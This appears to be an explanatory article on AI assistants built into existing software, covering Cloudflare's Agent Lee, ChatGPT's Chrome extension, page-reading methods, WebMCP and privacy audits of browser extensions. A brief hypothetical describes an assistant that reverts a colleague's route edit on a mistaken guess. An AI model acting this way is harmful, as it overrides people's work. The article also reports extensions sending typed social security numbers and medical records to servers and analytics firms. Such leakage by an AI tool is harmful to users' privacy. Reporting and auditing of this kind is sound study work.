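# AI assistants embedded in existing software: reading the screen, acting under the user's identity, and the effect on the user's work

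## What is an AI assistant inside existing software?

An AI assistant inside existing software is usually a chat panel beside an application that people already use, such as a spreadsheet, a mail program or a web dashboard that shows a company's customers their servers, sales or bills. The user has already logged in and has work on the screen, and types a request in ordinary language instead of searching for the right menu. Some assistants only answer questions about the application, while others operate it for the user by changing settings, sending messages and filling in forms.

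Such an assistant is either an in-product assistant, which comes from the company that runs the application, or a browser assistant, which usually comes from someone else. A browser assistant runs in the browser or in a browser extension and can read, and sometimes operate, any site the user has open.

Suppose the administrator of an online shop has a dashboard with a chart of failed requests. The chart has been flat all morning, then starts to climb. The administrator opens the assistant and types, "Why is this failing? Fix it."

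### From language model to assistant

A language model is a program that takes in text, and now usually images too, and produces text a small piece at a time, following patterns it learned in training. On its own, it cannot open a page in the shop's dashboard, look up an error count or change a setting. It also keeps nothing from one run to the next, so anything that should affect the answer has to be in the input.

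The limit on that input is the context window, which engineers measure in tokens (short words or fragments of longer ones). Releasebot's *Cloudflare AI Updates & Release Notes* lists Inkling 2 Small, a model that the network company Cloudflare began to offer its customers in November 2026, with a window of 1,048,576 tokens. That is very roughly three quarters of a million English words. Somebody still has to put the right material in the window, because even a million tokens of records from the wrong server will not help the administrator.

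Several parties supply the text. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the application places ahead of every conversation. It explains what the assistant is for, what it should leave alone and what in-house terms mean. Sometimes the customer can add to these instructions. *Transform dashboards into interactive data experiences with Looker agents* (Sonavane, 2026) describes an assistant for Looker, Google's business dashboard software. The analysts who maintain a dashboard can tell its assistant in plain language how to interpret the firm's business logic and how to tailor answers to their readers. For example, an analyst could specify that the shop counts a timed-out payment as a lost order but not as an error. The application then adds the user's message and, if the developer has arranged it, page context, which is information about the page the user is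 viewing.

So far, the program can talk about the errors, but it needs tools to look anything up. A tool is a function that the developer offers to the model by putting its name, a description and a list of required details into the context window. When the model outputs a tool call (in effect, "get error counts for the shop, last 60 minutes"), the surrounding software recognises the format, runs the function and adds the result to the window. The model only writes the request, which ordinary software can then carry out or reject.

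Then the software runs the model again with the new result included in its input, and repeats this until the model outputs a plain answer instead of another call. Engineers call this the agent loop. In the shop's case, the first call might fetch error counts by web address, which show that nearly all the failures come from the checkout page. A second call fetches recent configuration changes, including a colleague's 11:52 edit to a route, the rule that determines which program handles which address. A third call restores the old route, and a fourth fetches the error counts again to check whether the repair worked. The loop doesn't guarantee that the model's reasoning is sound. If the timing of the 11:52 edit was a coincidence, the assistant has undone a colleague's work and the errors will keep rising.

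Designs vary, and Agent Lee, the assistant in Cloudflare's dashboard, has only two tools. One searches the catalogue of requests that Cloudflare's systems accept from other programs, and the other runs code that makes those requests. *Introducing Agent Lee* (Czajkowski, Somaiah and Wilmoth) explains that models are trained on a huge amount of code in the programming language TypeScript but very few examples of tool calls. The model therefore writes a short script, which can chain several requests and return only the final result, instead of going around the loop once for each step. However, the model can't react to an intermediate result while the script is running unless it wrote the script to handle that result.

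The assistant is therefore more than the model inside it, and the two change on separate schedules. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company moved ChatGPT's Chat mode to a new model, GPT-6, on 7 October 2026 and left the models behind its Work mode unchanged. On 26 October, Work mode gained a new option, GPT-6.1 Terra. Someone who asked the same question in the same panel in September and in November could easily have received answers from different models.

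A developer can also give an assistant new abilities without changing the model. In April 2026, Agent Lee started every session without information from earlier ones. By November, it could search and summarise a user's past conversations because Cloudflare had given it access to the stored conversations. Information in old conversations can become outdated, so Agent Lee fetches live account data again before answering.

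### Agent Lee, an assistant inside the dashboard

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors. The company also hosts customers' programs and files, and its dashboard has grown with these services. Czajkowski and colleagues motivate Agent Lee with a case much like the shop administrator's. At two in the morning a Worker, a program that a customer runs on Cloudflare's network, begins to return 503 ("service unavailable") errors. The cause might be a storage bucket, a misconfigured route or a forgotten rate limit. The developer opens half a dozen tabs, looking for a pattern. Agent Lee is supposed to do that search from a single question, chart the error rate if that would help, and then repair the fault "on the spot".

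At its April 2026 launch, Cloudflare's Agent Lee had about 18,000 daily users and made about 250,000 tool calls a day. That is roughly 14 calls per user, which is consistent with a system that looks things up in live accounts rather than only repeating help pages. The total combines calls that only read data with calls that change something, so it doesn't show how often the assistant makes repairs. It isn't a count of individual requests either, since a single call can contain a whole script. Cloudflare also tracks the success rate of conversations, the accuracy of the information and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but the launch post gives no scores for these. The published figures therefore show that people use Agent Lee heavily, but not how often it finds the cause of a problem such as a 503 error.

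Cloudflare's *Agent Lee adds Write Operations and Generative UI* (2026) announced that month that Agent Lee had gone from a "passive advisor" to an "active assistant" that could make changes. Users could now ask it to edit DNS records (which connect a domain name to a server), adjust encryption settings or configure a Worker's routes, and it made each change only after the user confirmed it.

The product has changed since then. An April version of Cloudflare's documentation page, *Agent Lee*, carried a notice that the assistant was a beta for accounts on the Free plan only. By November 2026 the notice was gone. Its removal doesn't prove that the beta is over, but the assistant is probably no longer limited to Free accounts, because the page now explains how eligibility for support differs between the Free plan and other plans. Users can now ask the assistant to reverse a change it made earlier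 in the conversation, restrict it to read-only access, or have it prepare a support case.

According to the same page, Agent Lee can read a customer's Worker scripts, routes and security rules, but it cannot deploy applications or query raw logs, the line-by-line records of individual requests that often show why an odd failure happened. If a bad route is breaking the shop's checkout, Agent Lee can find the route and fix it on the spot, but if the cause is a mistake in the checkout program, it might find the mistake and still be unable to deploy a corrected version.

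Not all in-product assistants can do this much. The Looker assistant, which Google released as a preview in June 2026, answers questions about the data behind a dashboard, but Sonavane does not mention any ability to change the systems that the data comes from. The assistant does have direct access to the dashboard's tiles and the filters the user has applied. Agent Lee launched without this kind of access to what the user is viewing, and Czajkowski and colleagues listed knowledge of "what page you're on" among its later additions.

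### ChatGPT in Chrome, an assistant across every tab

OpenAI reached the same users through the browser, at first with its own, ChatGPT Atlas, which had the assistant built in. It later retired Atlas and, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade* describes, added new browsing features to users' existing Chrome browsers. TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs* tested the version from late July 2026, a side panel where users could ask about a video, a highlighted passage or a set of open tabs.

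On 15 October 2026 the extension gained the ability to act. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) describes how OpenAI divides the assistant's abilities between two modes. In Chat mode, ChatGPT gathers information from the open tabs. In Work mode, it can control the tabs to send messages, fill in forms, download files and sort the tabs into groups. *ChatGPT can now do more in Google Chrome* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the assistant goes through sofa listings in several tabs and ranks them using information it has about the user. In another of OpenAI's examples, the user asks it to fill out a registration form from an event brief "and stop before submitting". OpenAI said the update was available on all ChatGPT plans, though Rijo could not establish whether that includes tab control.

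In *OpenAI升级ChatGPT浏览器扩展*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, 杨 (2026) writes that the extension supports Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi as well as Chrome, and that ChatGPT by default asks permission before it first acts on a new site.

OpenAI's user guide *Using your computer and browser* suggests asking ChatGPT to compare this week's dashboard numbers with last week's and explain the biggest changes. The assistant can also change the filters or open a report. It works on sites where the user has already signed in, and the company behind the dashboard doesn't have to build anything to support it.

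An extension does this with permissions that the browser grants at installation. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* lists those used by a rival browser assistant. The "scripting" permission lets the assistant read the text of web pages, and "debugger" lets it click buttons, type and take screenshots. These permissions are broad. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* guide, which covers an earlier extension that connects Chrome to OpenAI's coding agent, warns that a prompt may ask for the right to "read and change all your data on all websites". OpenAI's own settings and confirmations apply in addition to the browser's permissions.

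An extension is so useful because it can use the browser's session, the stored state, including cookies, by which a site recognises a logged-in user. OpenAI's desktop app also contains a separate browser. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that this browser keeps its own state, while the Chrome extension works with the user's existing profile and signed-in session. An assistant in the built-in browser would see a login page instead of the shop's dashboard until the administrator signed in there, whereas in the administrator's own Chrome it can use the dashboard right away because the administrator is already signed in.

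| | In-product assistant: Agent Lee | Browser assistant: ChatGPT extension for Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| **What it can see** | Settings, scripts and usage data in the user's Cloudflare account, whether or not they are on the screen | Pages in the user's tabs, on any site the user allows |
| **Whose credentials it uses** | Keys that Cloudflare holds on its servers, for the account the user is logged in to | The user's own logged-in browser session |
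| **Who built it** | Cloudflare, which also runs the dashboard | OpenAI, which does not run the sites it works on |

Which assistant is more useful to the administrator depends on where the fault is. Agent Lee can fetch a route's configuration directly, even if it is five pages deep in the dashboard, whereas a browser assistant has to open and read those pages much as a person would. But if the checkout is failing because the shop's payment provider has an outage, and the provider's status page is open in the next tab, the browser assistant can read it. Agent Lee has no access to that page and may keep searching a Cloudflare account that has nothing wrong with it. The difference between them may shrink if sites adopt WebMCP, which OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* defines as a proposed standard for websites to offer tools directly to AI agents.

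With either kind, an assistant told "Why is this failing? Fix it" must first work out what "this" means. It might be the chart, the checkout page, one server out of twenty, or an artefact of a filter the administrator forgot to clear, and an assistant that picks the wrong one can correctly diagnose something else. Once it has found the fault, it needs permission to fix it. The administrator may have broad permissions over the shop's systems and not want to lend the assistant all of them to fix one broken route, and a trainee who is only allowed to view the dashboard can type the same request. The administrator is also dealing with an incident, so a question from the assistant at every step breaks their concentration, while a confident wrong answer may send them back to other work with the checkout still down.

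## How does the assistant know what the user is looking at?

When the administrator types "Why is this failing?", the word "this" refers to something on the screen, but the model has only what the surrounding software puts in its context window. The software can include many facts about the shop's account and still leave out which page, chart or row the administrator means.

### Account data and the view on the screen

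An in-product assistant usually fetches account data through an API, which lets one program request data from another. The response doesn't depend on what the user is viewing. Suppose the administrator's chart covers only phone visitors over the last 24 hours, but the assistant requests error counts for all visitors over the last hour. Phones are a small share of the shop's traffic, so the total looks normal and the assistant answers that nothing is failing. Its counts are accurate but don't match the chart. Agent Lee had this problem when it launched.

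The page's address is one simple clue, since it often contains the name of the account or server and sometimes the date range. But an application can change a lot while the address stays the same, such as when the user opens a side panel or ticks a row in a table. *Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026) analysed records of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites and found that in 2.5% of the steps that stayed on the same page, more than 90% of the page's elements changed. The paper attributes this to applications that swap their contents in place. An assistant that checked the screen only when a new page loaded would miss these changes.

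The company that runs an application can do better, because its code already tracks the selected dashboard and filters. GoodData's *Use Dashboard Context in AI Assistant* describes an experimental feature for business dashboards that adds the active dashboard, its title and the current filter values to each message the user sends. A user who has filtered the dashboard to Europe and the first quarter can then ask, "Why is revenue down?" If the user changes a filter during the chat, the next message includes the new value.

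Even so, the assistant receives less information than the user sees. GoodData's software doesn't track which charts are visible, so the assistant can't tell what "this chart" refers to until the user attaches one. Attaching a chart adds its name, type and metrics, and the slice of data on display. The software also leaves out drill paths, the clicks that take a user from a total down to one country and then one city, so the user may be looking at Lyon while the assistant's context contains only Europe. The chat panel displays the name of the active dashboard but not the filter values, so it doesn't remind users that a filter they have forgotten is affecting the answer.

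A browser assistant gets none of this application state unless the site hands it over. Otherwise it has to work from the page itself.

### The page as text

A browser builds a page from HTML, the markup language of the web, and keeps the result as a tree of elements called the DOM (Document Object Model). An extension can read this tree and pass it to the model. The DOM contains far more than the task requires, and sometimes more than the user would want to send. The pages that Kwon and Lee analysed had 2,473 nodes on average, while the median number of actions on a page during a task was six.

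*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which draws on a year of running a commercial browser assistant, gives the example of a "Total Weight (kg)" field in a web form. The field has a single text box, but its HTML is more than 100 lines long. The visible label is in a heading near the top, inside several containers used only for layout. The text box comes later and has no label of its own, only the internal identifiers of other elements, including the heading. The HTML also contains a placeholder, decorative icons and a warning that the question is required. To work out that the box takes a weight, the model has to match the identifiers to their elements, and it has to repeat this for every other field on the form.

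The browser has already done this matching for blind users. It builds an accessibility tree, a compact description of the page for screen readers (programs that read a page aloud), which gives each element's role, label and state. In that tree, the weight field takes two lines, slightly shortened here:

```
ref=38 heading "Total Weight (kg)"
ref=39 textbox "Total Weight (kg)" required
```

The model can now output a call to type a number into element 39, and the software that operates the browser maps 39 back to the real text box. The tree also includes parts of the page that a person would have to scroll to.

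However, the tree depends on the labels the site's developers supplied. Vardanyan found unlabelled buttons for opening date pickers and drop-down menus even in well-known form builders. The tree shows that such a button exists but not what it does, so the model has to infer its function. Some sites put all their help text at the end of the page, with nothing to connect it to the fields it explains.

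Other applications leave the tree almost empty. Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw most of their interface on a canvas, a rectangle that a program paints pixel by pixel, so the browser has no separate elements to list. Many dashboard charts work the same way, so the climbing line in the shop's chart may not be in the tree.

### The page as a picture

From a screenshot, a model that accepts images can see the shape of a chart, which window overlaps which, and which buttons are greyed out. An ordinary screenshot doesn't include anything below the edge of the window, and the model can only guess at exact values on a curve. Once the assistant spots a rise in a chart, it would do better to get the numbers through an API if one is available.

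Clicking is harder for the model than reading the screen, because it has to output the coordinates of the click. Vardanyan gives the example of a calendar with day cells 24 pixels wide. In tests in October 2025, OpenAI's Atlas browser sometimes had to try repeatedly for several minutes to select a date. OpenAI hadn't disclosed how Atlas read pages, so Vardanyan inferred from this behaviour that it worked from screenshots. The example is more than a year old, and newer models may well hit the right cell.

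A developer can spare the model from giving coordinates by having the software find the clickable elements in the DOM and draw a numbered box around each one on the screenshot. The model then outputs "click 5", and the software looks up element 5. This works well with a handful of buttons, but on the calendar the labels overlap and cover the dates. The software also can't number anything inside a canvas. Vardanyan also tried laying a grid over the page so that the model could name a square, as on a chessboard, but abandoned the idea because a grid fine enough to target a 24-pixel cell hid the page.

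*A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) compared screenshots with text descriptions of the screen as input to the same model, Qwen3-VL-32B, whose weights anyone can download. The test used 358 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work such as editing a spreadsheet or handling email. The model had 15 steps per attempt, and a task counted as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. The model solved 25 tasks (7.0%) with screenshots, 56 (15.6%) with the accessibility tree written out as a flat list, and 74 (20.7%) with a compressed version of the tree about a fifth as long. These results suggest that the choice of input can greatly affect how many tasks a given model solves. They don't indicate how often a current assistant succeeds, since a stronger model would probably do better with any of these inputs.

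One task used a flight-booking site that opened with a privacy consent dialog blocking the page. With the screenshot, the model identified the dialog but kept clicking in the wrong places until it ran out of steps. With the plain tree, it tried to use the booking form behind the dialog, because the tree listed the two side by side without indicating which was in front. The compressed tree put the dialog's elements in a separate group. With that version, the model first tried to close the dialog, then set the required switches, confirmed them and went on to the booking.

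To find dialogs, Takeshita and colleagues' software compares the screen at each step with the one before. If new elements appear while the rest of the screen stays the same, it treats them as a possible dialog. It also looks for words such as "cookie". Other rules remove duplicates and group elements by function. The team wrote the rules from 145 screens from the kinds of program in the benchmark, so an unfamiliar dashboard might need its own rules. Only the full combination produced the improvement. Used alone, removing duplicates and other clutter did no better than the plain tree, and the other two parts did worse (13.4% each).

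Vardanyan prefers a hybrid in which the model receives a new accessibility tree after every action and can request a screenshot when the tree isn't enough. If the model has to click on something in the screenshot, a second model that is better at locating objects lists the objects in it with reference numbers, in much the same form as the tree.

The hybrid also makes some safety checks easier. When the model clicks by reference, ordinary code can look up the label and block a click on anything called "refund" or "delete" until the user confirms it. A click at a pair of coordinates gives that code much less information. Vardanyan's assistant solved about 85% of the 53 challenges in the WebGames benchmark, compared with about 50% for earlier browser assistants. However, it also had different tools and instructions, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the hybrid view.

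### Changes after the assistant has read the page

A tree or a screenshot describes the page at one moment, but a live dashboard keeps changing, so the assistant can click the wrong thing. The software numbers the elements each time it reads the page, and a number can move from one element to another. Suppose element 10 is "Cancel" in the first snapshot and, after the page updates, "Delete" in the second. If the model chose "click 10" from the first snapshot, the software will click "Delete".

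Vardanyan's system adds a version number to each reference. "Cancel" becomes 1:10, meaning element 10 in snapshot 1. When the model outputs a click on 1:10, the software refuses it because the current snapshot is number 2. The model then gets an error message and a new snapshot, and can choose again. Giving every element a unique name across all snapshots would also prevent the mix-up, but longer names use more tokens.

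This check works only if the software has detected the change. If an application relabels a button from "Cancel" to "Delete" just after the software takes its snapshot, the version will still match and the click will go through. The software could catch this by reading the button's label again immediately before clicking.

Frequent checks slow the assistant down. Vardanyan tested a form with 28 fields, first with one action per call and then with several. Batching the actions cut the number of calls from 38 to 10 and the time from 245 seconds to about 105. But the model gets no new view of the page until a batch is finished, so batching is fine for a form whose fields don't change and riskier when the answer to one question changes the next.

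### How much of the page to keep

Some browser tools keep every snapshot in the conversation. If each snapshot takes 10,000 tokens, a task with 20 actions ends with 200,000 tokens of page text in the context window. The model processes the whole conversation again at every step, so over the task it processes 10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 2.1 million tokens of page text. If the software keeps only the latest snapshot, the model processes 200,000 in total.

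A million-token context window has room for all 20 snapshots, but the developer still has to pay to process them, and Vardanyan reports that models perform worse as the context gets longer.

Throwing away old snapshots has a drawback too, because the model loses anything on them that it didn't write down. Vardanyan's system therefore has the model add a short note to each action, with details it will need on another page, such as an order number. Suppose the administrator asks the model to compare this week's errors with last week's. If the model changes the date filter before noting the first figure, it has to go back to find that figure again.

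Even the latest snapshot may be too long. In Vardanyan's system, a smaller and cheaper model can read it first and pick out the parts that seem relevant. In one long task, this reduced the main model's page text from 10,000 tokens per step to between 500 and 1,000. The total cost fell by 57%, but the number of tool calls rose by 34%, from 38 to 51, because the main model sometimes had to retrieve parts that the smaller one had removed. These figures come from a single task, so they may not be typical, and the benefit would be smaller on simpler pages.

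The instructions to the smaller model create a bigger problem for dashboards. The model must keep every button and form but cut repetitive lists to the first five items. That makes sense for a catalogue of similar products, but in a list of twenty servers, the user came to see the rows, and the cut could remove the server that is failing.

Kwon and Lee's Region4Web divides the page by function instead. One small model splits the accessibility tree into regions, such as a navigation menu or a set of search filters, and another writes a short description of each region's purpose and current state. The assistant's main model uses these descriptions to choose the regions it needs. It receives the chosen regions in full and only a line about the purpose of each other region. If it has chosen badly, it can request the whole page, and it did so in 38% of tasks.

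While the assistant stays on the same page, the software updates what it has already extracted instead of repeating this process. In the website records, 52.9% of same-page steps changed nothing in the DOM, and about three-quarters changed less than 5% of it.

Kwon and Lee tested the full system on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks. GPT-5.1's success rate rose from 45.2% to 47.5%, while the page text it received at each step shrank by 30%. The gain is about 19 tasks, which could be luck for a single model, but the three other models they tested also improved, by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points.

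The results were less consistent on WebArena's content-management tasks, which are the closest to work in a business dashboard. GPT-5.1 fell from 57.1% to 54.5% and Qwen3.5-27B from 53.8% to 46.2%, while the other two models improved. A short description may leave out too much when the region is a table full of records.

Kwon and Lee also compared different ways of preparing the page for GPT-5.1, using a subset of 165 tasks:

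| What the model received | Tasks solved | Page text per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accessibility tree | 48.5% | 5,410 tokens |
| Tree divided into regions, without trimming | 50.3% | 5,922 tokens |
| Tree trimmed element by element | 46.1% | 4,013 tokens |
| Tree divided into regions, then trimmed | 53.9% | 3,814 tokens |

The two trimmed versions are similar in length, but the model solved about 13 more tasks with the one that kept or removed whole regions. Choosing elements individually can separate a button from the text that explains it, which may be why the model did worse with the element-by-element version than with no trimming. Neither method can recover content that is missing from the tree, so Region4Web is also weak on pages that draw their contents on a canvas.

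### Tools that the page declares

With all these methods, the assistant has to reconstruct information that the site's developers already have. WebMCP would let the developers declare some of it. A page gives the browser a list of tools, and an assistant in the browser can call them like its other tools.

In WebMCP's imperative form, the developer registers tools with JavaScript. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* demonstrates this with a page for booking consultations. The assistant calls a tool named "bookSlot" with a date, time, name and email address, whereas without WebMCP it would have to search about 40 DOM nodes to find the right time slot. According to *WebMCP*, an unofficial guide to the proposal, the browser runs the tool's function inside the page, with the user's session and the page's current state, and returns the result to the assistant.

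The declarative version is for pages that already have a suitable HTML form. The developer adds a few attributes, such as a tool name and description, and the browser turns the form into a tool. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment*, the trial plan from the open-source project behind Chrome, describes this as much less work than the imperative version because the site's existing functions can stay as they are. The plan also allows the assistant to come from either the browser or the site's developer, so an in-product assistant could use the tools too.

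The shop's dashboard could register one tool that returns the selected chart with its filters and figures, and another that changes the date range. The first would mostly settle what the user means by "this". But the site's developers have to add such a tool themselves, because WebMCP doesn't send a description of the screen. The assistant learns the page's state mainly from the list of tools, which the page can change as the user works. For instance, a tool for restoring an old route might appear only when the user has selected one. If a site registers only actions, the assistant will still need the accessibility tree or a screenshot to find out what the user is viewing.

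Google's WebMCP documentation (2026) lists other limits. An assistant has to visit a site to find out which tools the site has. A complex site will probably need extra code to keep the tools consistent with the interface. WebMCP also doesn't work in a frame that displays a page from another site unless the outer page allows it, which matters because companies often embed dashboards in other software this way. GoodData's feature similarly can't pass context from an embedded dashboard to an assistant that the customer has embedded separately.

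WebMCP is still a draft. In June 2026, Google (2026) invited developers to join an origin trial, a time-limited programme in which websites can use an experimental browser feature with real visitors. Chromium planned to run the trial from Chrome 149 to 156 and release the feature generally in version 157. On 5 November, the unofficial guide still listed Chrome and Edge as in trials, ChatGPT's desktop app as already supporting WebMCP, and the Brave browser as experimenting with it. In *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, Nabors (2026) notes that the draft's developers removed two functions in March and later moved the whole interface to a different part of the browser's programming model. Any site that adopted the early version would have had to rewrite some of its code.

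*WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting WebMCP into live products anyway. During the Chrome trial, pages registered imperative tools about 172 million times and declarative tools only about 20,000 times. Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who works on the proposal, gave these figures in a discussion in *Incubation* (W3C TAG, 2026), a review by the Technical Architecture Group of the W3C, the main web standards body. They show a strong preference for the imperative form, but they count registrations rather than websites, so a busy online shop that registers its tools on every page view could account for many of them.

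The main dispute is over whether sites should describe their functions separately for assistants. hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes the team behind WebKit, the browser engine in Apple's Safari, as arguing that they shouldn't. If an assistant can't tell what a button does, the team wants the developer to fix the page's markup, which would also help screen-reader users. The team also points out that the model still has to interpret a tool's name and description, and nothing guarantees that the tool's behavior matches its description. Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext* lists WebKit's position as "oppose", although the unofficial guide describes it as under discussion.

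Farolino (2026) replies that better markup would not be enough. Farolino argues that Apple's Mac applications are known for their accessibility, yet Apple's own assistant, Siri, operates them through declared actions much like WebMCP's tools. Even with perfect labels, the assistant would still have to read the page, click, wait and read again, whereas a tool can do the whole job in one call. Idan Levin, whose company published a benchmark comparing the two approaches, reported in the W3C discussion that operating the page used about five to ten times as many tokens per task as calling tools and took four to five times as long. The benchmark covers only tasks for which someone has written suitable tools.

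The argument about speed is convincing for common tasks on sites that maintain their tools well. It doesn't address another concern in the architecture group's interim comments of 26 October. Some members fear that WebMCP will remove a reason for developers to make their pages accessible, and they want the declarative form fully worked out before browsers release the imperative one. If developers neglected their labels, screen-reader users would lose the most. Assistants would also work less well, because they would still depend on the accessibility tree for anything the site's tools didn't cover.

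## What may the assistant see, and who decides?

When the administrator asks "Why is this failing?", the software sends the contents of the context window to the computer that runs the model, which usually belongs to another company. The shop's dashboard may contain customers' names and addresses, and the administrator's other tabs may show email or a bank account.

### From the page to the model

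Agent Lee fetches account data when a question requires it. The data doesn't travel far, because most of it was already on Cloudflare's computers and the model runs on Cloudflare's own service.

A browser extension usually involves two additional companies, its maker and the supplier of its model. It copies text from the page and sends it with the user's question to the maker's server, which passes both to the supplier. The answer comes back the same way. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, found that nine of ten popular Chrome extensions generated their answers through their own servers. The tenth, ChatGPT for Google, sent questions straight from the browser to ChatGPT through the user's own account.

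Each company that handles a conversation can keep a copy. Cloudflare keeps conversations with its assistant, Agent Lee, for a year after the user's last message, so a conversation in regular use doesn't expire. It also logs requests to the model, and the assistant's documentation gives no separate time limit for those logs. A company can delete a stored conversation, but text it has used for training can still affect the model's later answers, and models sometimes reproduce such text. Cloudflare says it doesn't currently train AI models on conversations, prompts or account data, and promises to give notice before changing this. A user of an extension may have to check the storage and training terms of both the extension's maker and the model's supplier.

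### When the assistant reads

Agent Lee receives no data from users who never open its panel, and GoodData's assistant receives nothing about the dashboard until the user sends a message.

Other software reads the screen continuously. Vekaria and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Recall, which records the user's screen and processes the recordings with AI on the same computer. An assistant with such a record could tell the administrator when the chart began to climb and which page was open just before. Agent Lee would have to reconstruct this from account data. But the record also includes pages the user never meant to ask about. Keeping the record on the computer avoids sending it to another company, though anyone who breaks into the computer may find all of it in one place.

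Even when an assistant reads only on request, what counts as a request isn't always obvious. Vekaria and colleagues found that two of the extensions, Sider and one named Copilot: AI Assistant, generated an answer whenever the user ran an ordinary web search. Five waited for the user to call them, and the other three did some of each.

A broad request can also expose unrelated pages to the assistant. Rijo lists an example prompt from OpenAI that asks the ChatGPT extension to look at all the open tabs and compare the contractors. The assistant has to work out which tabs are about contractors, so a page of medical results could end up in its context window along with the builders' quotes.

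### What browser assistants send

An outsider can test a company's description of its assistant by recording what leaves the browser. Vekaria and colleagues did this for the ten extensions, which had between 30,000 and 4 million installs each, by routing Chrome's traffic through a program that decrypted and logged it. They visited 20 websites, half public and half behind a login, using their own accounts for services such as email, banking and health records. On each site they asked the assistant to summarise the page and then answer a follow-up question about it, for 200 tests in all.

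On a university health portal, several assistants sent medical records to their makers' servers and could answer questions about the patient's history. On a US tax refund page, Merlin sent the social security number that a researcher had typed into a form. It was the only extension that recorded what users typed into forms. The extensions differed widely in how much they took:

| Extension | What it took from the page |
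|---|---|
| Merlin | The page's content and whatever the user had typed into its forms |
| Harpa | The full DOM, on all 20 sites |
| TinaMind | Part of the text visible in the window |
| Wiseone | The page's content, after asking for consent on each new site |
| Perplexity | For summaries, the page's address, which its server used to fetch its own copy |

Perplexity's method protects pages behind a login, because its server isn't logged in. For the same reason, it couldn't summarise the shop's dashboard.

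Some data also went to companies that had no part in answering users' questions. Merlin sent the text of the questions to Google Analytics, which measures how people use websites and apps. Harpa and MaxAI sent page addresses to Mixpanel, another analytics service. The traffic shows that the extensions sent this data, but not whether anyone used it for advertising.

Users could not have learned all this from the Chrome Web Store. Merlin's disclosures there covered identifying information and location, but not website content. Harpa's covered website content, but its store page also included the statement "we do not collect or sell userdata".

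None of the ten extensions monitored scrolling, clicks or navigation in the background, so these results don't show that they spied on idle users. The medical records left the browser after a researcher had asked for a summary of them, and an assistant that runs on a server can't summarise a record without receiving it. The form contents and the analytics traffic are harder to justify, since a person who asks for a summary has no reason to expect either.

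The assistants' answers about private pages were more often incomplete, and Vekaria and colleagues take this as a sign that most extensions treat such pages with care. But they also explain that the extensions couldn't read some parts of pages that the browser keeps in separate trees, which is why they got card numbers and transaction amounts at a bank wrong or left them out. This protection is accidental and would disappear if the extensions could read those parts.

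They also say that collecting medical and student records clearly violates two US privacy laws, HIPAA and FERPA. That seems too strong, because HIPAA mainly binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, and FERPA binds schools. Neither law is likely to cover an extension that the patient or student chose to install.

The team also tested whether the assistants built profiles of their users. They posed as a rich man in his thirties from southern California who loved horses, and asked yes-or-no questions such as "Am I rich?" In one version, they first stated these facts in web searches or in the chat. Four extensions then got all five attributes right (location, age, gender, wealth and interests) and still used them in a new tab.

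In another version, the researchers only visited pages that hinted at the same facts. Monica and Sider got the man's age and interest in horses right, but they gave the same answers in a control test with no hints. Merlin and MaxAI had missed all five attributes in the control, but in this version Merlin got the interest in horses right and MaxAI got both. The study is therefore good evidence that some assistants remember what users type, but much weaker evidence that they build profiles from browsing.

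The study is from March 2025, and these extensions may have changed since. Two later audits examine AI services' own chat interfaces, so neither can show what the current ChatGPT or Claude extension takes from other sites' pages. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) analyses the network traffic of the 20 most popular AI chatbots, and *FORGETMENOT* (2026) uses invented accounts to test what five commercial AI agents remember under three memory settings.

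### Limiting what the assistant sees

The dashboard name in GoodData's chat panel is a context indicator, a label that shows where the assistant's page context comes from. If the user has several dashboards open in different tabs, the assistant uses the one where the user opened the chat, and the label can prevent mix-ups by showing which one that is.

The assistant can read more than the indicator shows. GoodData explains that context adds information without restricting the assistant to the selected dashboard, so the assistant may also use other data the user has access to. Users can clear the context to ask a broader question, but their earlier messages and the answers stay in the conversation, so someone who has asked about the wrong customer's figures should start a new chat.

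Users can also choose the context themselves. In Foxglove's *Agent sidebar*, in a program for inspecting robot data, the user types @ and picks a data stream for the assistant to focus on. This helps with relevance but doesn't limit what the assistant can read, because it can run read-only tools without asking. The user can open a list of every tool call, with the exact request and result. This list is a better record of what the assistant read than a label above the chat, but it only appears once the assistant has read the data.

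Excluding data altogether is the stronger protection, because the model can't reveal a password it never received. Agent Lee has no access to payment methods, invoices, login credentials or API tokens (keys that programs use to log in). But a rule that excludes a type of data may miss copies stored elsewhere. Agent Lee can read customers' scripts, so if a developer has pasted a payment provider's key into a checkout script, the model might receive it.

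For browser assistants, Vekaria and colleagues recommend checking the site's domain before reading the page. A blocklist of banks and health portals would have stopped the assistants from reading the medical records in their tests, even when the user asked for a summary by mistake. It wouldn't protect a doctor's letter in an email account the user allows, or customers' addresses in the shop's dashboard. Consent for each site, as in Wiseone, has the same weakness, since the user agrees before knowing what every page will contain.

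### Whether to have the assistant at all

A person who doesn't want Agent Lee can leave its panel closed. In a company, administrators may make the decision. Foxglove lets them turn its assistant on or off for the whole organisation. It is on by default, except for Enterprise customers, who have to turn it on. The exception may exist because large customers often want to review where their data goes before they allow a new service.

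Mozilla added a switch to its Firefox browser after a dispute with users. In late 2025, Mozilla's incoming chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, talked in interviews about bringing AI into the browser. Many users reacted angrily, even though the features were optional. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Enzor-DeMeo (2026) admits he "missed the message" and says he sped up work on the switch, partly because he was annoyed to see AI "pop up everywhere".

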